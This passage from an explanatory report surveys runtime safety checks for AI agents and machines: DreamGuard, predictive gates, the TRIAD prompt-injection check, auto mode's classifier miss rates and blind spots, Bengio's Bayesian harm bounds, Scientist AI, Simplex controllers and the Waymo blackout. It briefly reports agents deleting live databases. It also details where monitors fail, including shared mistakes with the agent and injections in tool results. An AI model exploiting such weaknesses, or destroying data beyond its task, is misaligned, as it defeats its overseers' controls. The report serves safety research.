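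If the first score is above a threshold, DreamGuard blocks the action. If a combination of the two scores is above another threshold, it holds the action, which also interrupts the agent but indicates weaker or slowly accumulating evidence. Otherwise the action passes. The thresholds come from tasks known to be safe. With 99 such tasks and a target of 5 per cent false alarms, the program would record the highest score in each task, rank these scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 95th. A new safe task of the same kind would then exceed the threshold at most 5 per cent of the time. This method gives no guarantee about how many dangerous actions DreamGuard will miss.

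The promise also fails when the tasks change. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and then used the same thresholds on three others:

| Benchmark | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (separate test tasks) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

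Judging by the percentages, the excellent results in the first row come from a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe tasks, with one error of each kind. The other rows are a better guide to what a new customer would get. At a false-alarm rate of 9.8 per cent, an office that gives its agents 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have 98 tasks interrupted. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from the new setting, which seems essential. DreamGuard's main advantage is speed. It takes about 25 milliseconds per action, while a rival that has a language model reason about the future took over 400 times as long.

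(Confusingly, there is a second ProbGuard. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the chance that a chatbot's half-written answer will end up unsafe. For each opening they let the chatbot finish the answer 16 times, count the unsafe endings and train the check to predict that share. Its estimates were much closer to the measured shares than those of earlier checks, so calibration is achievable when harm is common enough to count. But it judges text and not actions, and 16 samples can hardly tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.)

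### Does predicting the consequences make agents safer?

DreamGuard is one of several checks that predict an action's consequences before allowing it. Several papers report good results with this approach. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens between the prediction and the result. Its predictor was a language model that described the likely consequences when given the proposed action and the safety rules. The study did not test DreamGuard itself.

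The study compared three settings. In the first, the agent worked without predictions. In the second, it could consult the predictor and was free to ignore the answer. In the third, a gate ran the predictor on every eligible action, blocked any that were judged risky, and asked the agent to revise them. The study tested four models in two simulated environments, one with digital office tasks and one with household chores. By default, the same model served as both agent and predictor.

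Each cell below gives the results for no prediction, optional advice and the gate, in that order. The first two columns of results are scores out of 100, and the last is the percentage of chores the agent finished with confirmed safety.

| Model | Digital: obeying safety rules | Digital: completing the task | Household: finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
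| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The predictor's advice did little to prevent unsafe actions. Agents consulted it in 25 to 47 per cent of digital tasks, and afterwards they changed their next action about nine times in ten. But the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most 20 per cent of the time. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without further checks.

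On digital tasks, the gate did better than the paper's title might suggest. It raised the safety score for all four models, though task completion fell by more than four points for two of them. On household chores, it helped Gemini a lot, harmed GLM and made little difference to the other two. Small differences here mean little, because GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available, even though the model never consulted it. Chance, or just the presence of an extra tool, can evidently change the rate by that much.

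The gate also multiplied the amount of text the models processed by about 6.3 on digital tasks, from 135,000 to 850,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, and by about 3.2 on household chores.

The researchers then tested the predictions in isolation, using seven models and recordings of past tasks. The models had to predict whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The later action was up to five actions ahead on digital tasks and up to two on household chores. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting later ones. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns about anything is right 95 per cent of the time.

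Strangely, corrupting the predictions raised the safety score. With Qwen on the digital tasks, replacing the predictor's explanation with irrelevant text raised the score by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. When the researchers reversed the predictions, so that the gate blocked actions that looked safe and allowed those that looked risky, the safety score rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7.

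Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't use the content of predictions faithfully. The irrelevant-text result supports a narrower conclusion, because that test changed only the explanation, and the gate still blocked or allowed each action according to the original prediction. It shows that the safety came from the blocking and that the explanation mostly helped the agent finish its work. The reversed predictions show that an agent that gets hardly anything done breaks few rules, so a safety score is nearly useless without a completion score.

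In another test, the researchers ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and gave the agent the real outcome. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Correct information about the next step wasn't enough to prevent every violation, because an action can be harmless when the agent takes it and still lead to a violation later.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, also found that a warning alone does little. Across the existing checks they tried, fewer than 38 per cent of detected prompt injections were stopped. Their own check, TRIAD, returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update", and "update" comes with written advice on which part of the plan to drop. When one agent, Kimi-2.5, faced injections hidden in tool results, TRIAD let 7.7 per cent of attacks succeed and the agent completed 75 per cent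 of its proper tasks. An earlier check that gave only a vague hint let through 2.9 per cent, but the agent completed just 10 per cent of its tasks. Most people would prefer TRIAD for a household assistant, but the earlier, stricter check might be better for an agent with access to something irreplaceable.

### When the checker makes the same mistake as the agent

A second model helps most when it makes mistakes in different cases from the first, which is less likely when both are the same model. At launch, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent it supervised often did too. If the model takes "clean up old branches" to include shared branches when it acts, it may well read the phrase the same way when it checks the action. The classifier doesn't see the agent's commentary, so the agent can't argue for its mistake, but the classifier can still make the same mistake independently.

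The agent in AmPermBench was also Sonnet 4.6, so the classifier's 70 per cent miss rate there fits this explanation. Ji and colleagues didn't test a different classifier on the same actions, so the result doesn't prove it. The problem also isn't confined to copies of one model, since the human testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely caught what the classifier had missed.

Using a checker from a different company doesn't guarantee a better check. In a small test by Zhao and colleagues with Qwen as the agent, the gate raised the digital safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen also made the predictions, by 2.7 when Gemini made them and by 3.7 when DeepSeek did. Gemini and DeepSeek may have been worse at this task or have blocked less often, so the result isn't a reason to use the same model for both roles.

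Giving the classifier information that doesn't come from the agent may help more than using a different model. Since launch, Anthropic has given it facts from the program, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This lets the classifier treat a destination as public even when the agent has assumed it is private. Apollo Research attacked auto mode before and after changes of this kind. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

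Fixed rules can also prevent some misses. Auto mode's classifier is now designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, even if the user requests them. The classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented to these actions, which is where most of the examined misses occurred, but it still has to recognise them.

Shared mistakes matter most when many people use the same check. A miss rate of 17 per cent is an average, so the check may stop nearly all deletions of one kind and miss nearly all of another. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. If a faulty update led thousands of those agents to attempt a deletion of the second kind, the check would miss nearly all of them.

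## Can the probability of harm be bounded mathematically?

Anthropic could measure auto mode's miss rate only on the kinds of action it had tried. Some researchers want an upper limit on the probability of harm, calculated before each action, that holds even for failures nobody has seen.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that could bound the probability of harm. Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

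The bank's limit of $2,500 a month on the bill-paying assistant is a simple case. The world model could be a ledger with a running total for the month and a single payment service through which money can leave. The specification is that the total never exceeds $2,500. The verifier checks a proof that the payment service refuses any payment that would break the limit, whatever the requests and their order. The proof doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves, so it holds for any language model, however faulty.

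If the specification is "never make a payment the owner would regret", somebody has to define regret, and the world model has to cover the owner, the companies she deals with and the fraudsters who write to her, as well as the ledger.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
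|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to define | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

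They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, where it can at least calculate how much of the possible inputs it hasn't covered. Ordinary testing ranks well below that. Auto mode's specification would probably rank at level 2, since its rules are in ordinary language and a language model interprets them.

The programme looks most practical for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably can't be logged into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Their household robot example is much less convincing, because its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the problem without formalising it.

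It is unclear whether anyone can model a world with people in it. One suggestion in the paper is to let the model allow a whole set of behaviours for each person and require safety under all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a driverless car that must be safe whatever other drivers do might not be able to drive at all.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 200, this lower bound is 98 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent is far too much if the possible harm is a catastrophe, and a better proof wouldn't reduce it because it comes from errors in the model.

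They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true of a system that plots against its owners, but the argument doesn't apply to accidents. An agent can empty a live database because a test setting has the wrong address, without having an accurate model of anything. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

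### Shielding: blocking with a known model

When an accurate model exists, the calculation is fairly easy. A shield is a program that uses such a model to calculate how likely each available action is to lead to an unsafe state, and blocks the actions that are too risky.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner moves along rows of floor beside a staircase, and its maker knows that it slips one row towards the stairs in 2 per cent of moves. If the limit on the probability of a fall is 0.1 per cent, the shield blocks any move along the row at the edge. It allows two moves along the next row, because the robot would fall only if it slipped both times, which has a probability of 0.04 per cent.

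No such model exists for an assistant that reads email from strangers. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a check can bound the risk when nobody knows the true model. They compare their method to the probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues (2020), but theirs starts with many candidate models and uses data to estimate how plausible each one is.

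### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues call each candidate model a theory. A theory gives a probability to everything the check might observe, and a probability of harm to every action. Its prior is the weight it has before any data arrive. Its posterior is its weight afterwards:

posterior = prior × probability of the data under the theory / the sum of the same product over all theories.

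Suppose the owner of the bill-paying assistant starts hiring tradespeople through a new app. She pays the first three invoices herself, and all are genuine. The assistant then proposes to pay a fourth. The check uses three theories: all the app's invoices are genuine (A), 1 in 100 is fraudulent (B), or half are fraudulent (C).

| Theory | Prior | Probability of three genuine invoices | Posterior | Probability that the fourth is fraudulent | Posterior × probability of fraud |
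|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 66.4% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 97.0% | 32.2% | 1% | 0.32% |
| C | 10% | 12.5% | 1.4% | 50% | 0.69% |

The last column adds up to 1.0 per cent, which is the average estimate of the risk. If the operator's limit is 2 per cent, a check that uses the average approves the payment. The cautious rule instead uses the estimate from the theory with the largest figure in the last column. That theory is C, and its estimate is 50 per cent, so the rule rejects the payment.

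Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. A vote could go against that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm can't be lower than the correct member's estimate. The rule also takes account of each theory's posterior probability, because otherwise one absurd theory could block every action.

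To state the result exactly, write *w*(τ) for the posterior of a theory τ, and *h*(τ) for the probability of harm that τ gives to the proposed action. Let *T* be the true theory and *K* the theory with the largest *w* × *h*. Proposition 3.3 assumes a list of distinct theories that includes *T*, a prior above zero for *T*, and observations that are independent draws from a source that never changes. Then, with probability 1, there is some number *N* such that after *N* or more observations

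*h*(*T*) ≤ *h*(*K*).

The proof relies on the fact that, with enough independent data, the true theory *T* ends up with a larger posterior *w* than any other theory. If *K* is a different theory, its *w* is smaller than *T*'s but its product *w* × *h* is at least as large, so its *h* must be larger.

But the operator can't tell whether the check has reached *N*. If theory C is true, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five invoices are all genuine. The rule would then switch to theory B, put the risk at 1 per cent and approve a payment that has a 50 per cent chance of going to a fraudster.

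### A bound for changing data

An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because what it does now affects what it sees next. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption. The check ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and chooses a number α between 0 and 1. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let *S* be the set of theories it keeps, and let δ be the chance of failure that the operator will tolerate. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of *T*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every possible action,

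*h*(*T*) ≤ the largest *h*(τ) among the theories in *S*.

This works because the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The true theory can look bad for a while through bad luck, but a small enough α keeps it in *S* unless the luck is very bad.

A smaller α makes the check more cautious. In the invoice example, with α = 0.01, the check keeps theory C, whose posterior is 1.4 per cent, so it rejects the fourth invoice. With α = 0.05, it drops C, puts the risk at 1 per cent and approves the invoice. If C is true, its prior of 10 per cent allows a failure chance of just over 10 per cent with α = 0.01 and just over 50 per cent with α = 0.05.

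With α = 0.01, the check would drop C after four genuine invoices in a row. If C were true, a run like this would happen 1 time in 16, or about 6 per cent, which is within the 10 per cent.

The failure chance δ covers the agent's whole run, which is an advantage over a guarantee that covers only one action at a time. But the operator's limit on *h* applies to each action separately, so small permitted risks add up over a session.

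### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated bandit problem, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 10 options, called arms. Each arm has 10 features that are either on or off. The agent can see which features are on, but not which ones are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has switched on, and the actual reward varies around that average.

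If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at about the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the dangerous ones. They did this to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety.

Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory, and all the theories have the same prior probability. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each guardrail, or rule for blocking arms. An episode ended if the guardrail blocked every arm.

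| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| Uses the true theory (impossible in practice) | almost no deaths under a strict risk limit, many under a limit of 10% |
| Uses the average over theories | no deaths under a strict limit, frequent deaths under looser ones; usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Proposition 3.3 | very cautious, much like Proposition 4.5 with a low α |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | blocks almost everything, so few deaths and little reward |
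| Proposition 4.5, middling α | close to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | rarely blocks anything, so frequent deaths; more reward, until early deaths start to reduce it |

Even the guardrail with perfect knowledge does badly when the limit is a 10 per cent risk of death per action, because 25 actions at that limit together carry a 93 per cent chance of dying.

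The experiment confirms that changing α trades deaths against reward. It doesn't show that the cautious rule gives a better tradeoff than the plain average. The guarantee also requires α to be smaller than the true theory's prior, which is 1/1,024 here, so it doesn't apply when α is above about 0.001. The intermediate settings are presumably above that.

In a separate test without explosions, the rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the guarantee required. But for large α, that was mostly because the rule overestimated the risk of fairly safe arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, the estimate was usually too low. An operator therefore can't judge such a check by how often its estimates are high enough across all actions.

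### What the bound takes for granted

The result requires the true theory to be among the candidates. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate theories are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. The posterior will swing forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. Bengio and colleagues say that, for independent data, the result can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the candidates closest to it. But a theory can predict nearly all observations well and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

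Another way to include the truth is to put every possible computer program on the list and give shorter programs a higher prior. This makes the prior of a complicated truth extremely small. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a theory of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has a prior of around 10^−301. For a failure chance of 1 per cent, α would have to be below 10^−303. Theory C would then remain in *S* until about 1,000 genuine invoices had arrived in a row.

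More data would never rule out some alarming theories. Consider a theory that the app's invoices are genuine until 1 January and always fraudulent afterwards. Until that date, it fits the data as well as theory A does, so genuine invoices don't count against it. If α is small enough to keep this theory, the check stops every payment on 1 January. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories of this kind can survive any amount of data, and list excessive caution among their open problems.

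They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe actions, as the owner did when she paid the first three invoices. If she had left them to the assistant, the cautious rule would have blocked the first one, and the check would never have had the evidence needed to approve a later one.

Calculating the posteriors is another obstacle. A computer can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but not every theory about how a household's payments could go wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors directly. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that these estimates become more accurate with more computing power, so such a guardrail could become safer as computers improve. However, finding the set *S* is much harder than estimating the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues hope that a network could learn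 to search for cautious theories, or that partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, would be enough.

When a neural network calculates the numbers, the bound also has the weaknesses of learned risk estimators. An agent might find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors, so the propositions don't yet guarantee anything about a check that someone could build.

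Somebody must also define harm as a yes-or-no event before its probability can be bounded, but an owner might only say "don't get me into trouble". Bengio and colleagues want the theories to include different interpretations of such an instruction, so that a cautious check would take the stricter plausible reading seriously. They don't show how to turn ordinary language into yes-or-no events.

Even a clear definition can fail if the records are wrong. One theory might be that an invoice is harmful when it is fraudulent, and another that it is harmful when somebody records it as fraudulent. The two theories make the same predictions as long as every fraud gets recorded. After the first unrecorded fraud, the theory about records fits the data better, and a check based on that theory would not flag a fraud that leaves no record.

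Bengio and colleagues reply that, if α is small, the check keeps both theories until the first recording failure. If the true theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the check may be able to prevent the first case of tampering. It wouldn't help when the owner overlooks a fraudulent bill for $40.

### Scientist AI as the check

An ordinary language model may be a poor source for the probabilities. Developers train it to imitate what people write, and then often to give answers that people rate highly. It may therefore acquire some human goals or tell people what they want to hear. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It would check an agent's proposed action by estimating the probability of various harms, and the action would go ahead only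 if those probabilities were within the operator's tolerance for risk.

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded, has developed the proposal further. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the predictor would work:

1. A program turns the training material into statements that are true or false. If a website claims that an investment is safe, the data record only that the website made the claim.
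2. The predictor learns to estimate how probable each statement is, given all the data. It treats "this investment is safe" as a possible explanation of why the website made the claim, and estimates its probability separately.
3. Training never rewards the predictor for what its predictions cause. If it did, a predictor might learn to forecast a bank run because the forecast would help bring one about.
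4. Ordinary code compares the probability of harm if it releases an output with the probability if it withholds it. When the increase is too large, it withholds the output.

The code measures the increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Going from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds about 2.3, and so does going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The comparison assumes that withholding an action is safe, which may not be true when the action is paying a bill that is due today.

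This check's estimate is meant to approximate the average over theories, rather than follow the most cautious plausible one. A theory that predicts harm but has a small posterior can therefore be outweighed, as C was in the invoice example. Bengio and colleagues rely on conservative thresholds to compensate.

Their main theorem concerns a different danger, which is that training might accidentally produce a predictor that understates risks in a way that makes a disaster possible. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The theorem is

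probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If *R* were 1 in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a billion.

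Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each user. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only 1 predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

They say this figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example depends heavily on independence. A predictor that wrongly treats one kind of flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that single reason, which is a common-cause failure. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. That is plausible, but the theorem only assumes that *C* is finite, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number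 in practice.

The theorem also leaves out much of what goes wrong with agents today. It doesn't cover prompt injection, deliberate misuse or honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. It doesn't address harm that could easily follow from a single wrong prediction either. For example, one error by a check would have been enough to let through the deletion of PocketOS's database.

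A predictor might also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Bengio and colleagues want it to reason through written statements whose probabilities affect the final answer, so that a made-up explanation would make its predictions worse. They accept that some of its internal knowledge might never appear in words.

The 2026 paper is a formal argument, and part of the design doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the program that prepares the training data, but no finished algorithm. They propose testing the theory by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training results. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search could have missed them.

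*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would estimate the benefits, the harms and its own uncertainty, while independent verification and operational controls provided further protection. This seems a sensible way to use a predictor whose guarantees are still conditional. Bengio and colleagues intend to train their predictor from scratch, but suggest that experiments could retrain an existing language model on data prepared in their way. Such an experiment could show, before the full design is complete, whether the retrained model estimates risks more accurately than the original.

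## What changes when the system moves in the physical world?

Engineers can sometimes prove things about a physical machine that they can't prove about an office agent. A car's braking distance follows from its speed and its brakes, but no equation can predict what strangers will email to a bill-paying assistant.

In other respects, machines are harder to make safe. Nobody can undo a collision, and a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) travels two metres in a tenth of a second, which leaves no time to ask a person for approval. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, because a car keeps moving when its driving software switches off.

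A coding agent stopped by a false alarm can usually just retry, but a false alarm in a moving car can cause a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that federal investigators traced the crash to a diagnostic check that could mistake a harmless rounding error for a sign that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

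### A simple controller in reserve

In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Around the third shout, an automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up.

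Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, which combines three components:

- The primary controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It can be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a person.
- The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking hard in a straight line, and engineers can verify it thoroughly.
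- The monitor decides whose command reaches the motors.

In the version called the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches between a primary controller and a backup. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a monitor that predicts where the primary controller's command would take the machine in the next time step. If that state is safe, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the backup's command.

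A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define the safe set as the states from which a machine can avoid accidents for ever, given what its motors and brakes can do.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks the car's position ten times a second, so the car travels two metres between checks. At 28 metres from the wall, the next check will come at 26 metres, which still leaves room to stop, so the primary controller keeps control. At 26 metres, the next check would come at 24 metres, which is too late, so the backup controller brakes immediately and the car stops a metre from the wall.

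As with the bank's spending limit, the proof doesn't depend on what the primary controller does, so a company can replace the controller's neural network every week without verifying the monitor and backup again. The monitor also has no language model that might misread a situation the same way as the system it supervises.

But the proof depends on the model of the car. If the road is wet and the brakes are only half as good as assumed, the car in the example hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. Engineers can always assume bad brakes, but then the car will often brake when it doesn't need to. The monitor also relies on sensors to detect the wall. If the sensors register a flooded road as merely wet, the car will drive into the water even if the braking calculation is perfect. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller but can't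 fully replace that confidence.

### Braking before the last moment

A Simplex switch does not intervene until the last safe moment, when it takes over completely from the primary controller. This abrupt takeover is unpleasant for passengers and the driver behind. A control barrier function instead restricts the primary controller gradually as the danger gets closer.

The engineer chooses a quantity *h* that measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The rule is

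rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*,

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the machine may use up its margin. When *h* is large, it may shrink quickly. As *h* approaches zero it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

For the car, *h* can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With α at 0.5 per second, the rule gives these limits for a car travelling at 20 metres per second:

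| Distance to the wall | *h* | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 75 m | speeding up, by at most 7 m/s each second |
| 65 m | 40 m | holding its speed, but not speeding up |
| 45 m | 20 m | only braking, by at least 4 m/s each second |
| 25 m | 0 m | only full braking, 8 m/s each second |

A program called a safety filter applies the rule by changing the primary controller's command as little as possible. If the neural network outputs a command for gentle braking of 2 at 45 metres, the filter raises it to 4. If the command is for 6, the filter does not change it.

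Hobbs and colleagues credit these filters with smooth corrections. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) criticises them for chattering, in which the commands flip rapidly back and forth, and for the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is moving. It favours Simplex for machines with little computing power and little time. Which method works better probably depends on the machine, but both require someone to express each hazard as a formula, which is easy for the distance to a wall but very hard for the risk that a child will run into the road.

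### Where a driverless car goes when it gives up

A backup controller needs a safe state to aim for. For driverless cars, this is the minimal risk condition. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), proposed in January 2026, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Under rules adopted that April, manufacturers must describe how their cars reach this condition, and how a car without a driver comes to a controlled stop if its driving system is too badly damaged to reach it.

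A stopped car is much safer on a quiet side street than on a railway crossing, and how it stops matters too. The California State Assembly paper cites research finding that 58 per cent of the driverless-car crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figure doesn't show who was at fault, but federal regulators investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking, and Cruise had to correct its software.

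In a worse case in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. The safe fallback would have been to stay stopped, even in the middle of the road.

The proposed definition also considers only the risk of a crash. It doesn't mention the ambulance that may be waiting behind the stopped car.

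### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, according to its filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo designed its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car but doesn't steer it, to confirm that it can go. The car waits for the answer, which normally comes promptly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests out of caution when it had few cars on the road.

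For the first few hours this worked, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and answers slowed down. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections, which made traffic worse.

A small overload can produce a long queue. Suppose 70 assistants need 30 seconds for each request, so that together they answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with 130 requests a minute, but if 180 arrive, the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are standing still, and the last one will wait nearly three minutes. The figure of 70 comes from a city hearing in March 2026, and the other numbers in this example are invented. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at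 San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* puts the number on duty at any given time at about 70. If KQED is right, fewer than 70 may have been working that evening.

At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire (Mass Transit, 2026). About nine minutes later, Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

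Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of them, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. If only 829 cars were in the area, some must have stopped more than once, so KQED and the city's transport authority were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals and that ordinary traffic caused some of them.

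The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Since July 2026, state law has required companies like Waymo to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

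### More assistants, or fewer requests?

The cars did roughly what their designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one confused car, because other traffic can usually get around it, but it is a bad fallback when hundreds of cars do it at once. According to a legal commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the remote assistants handle each car separately.

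Waymo has since made two technical changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there the reason the signals are out, so they need to send fewer requests. At the hearing, the company said it had also improved its staffing for emergencies but wouldn't give numbers.

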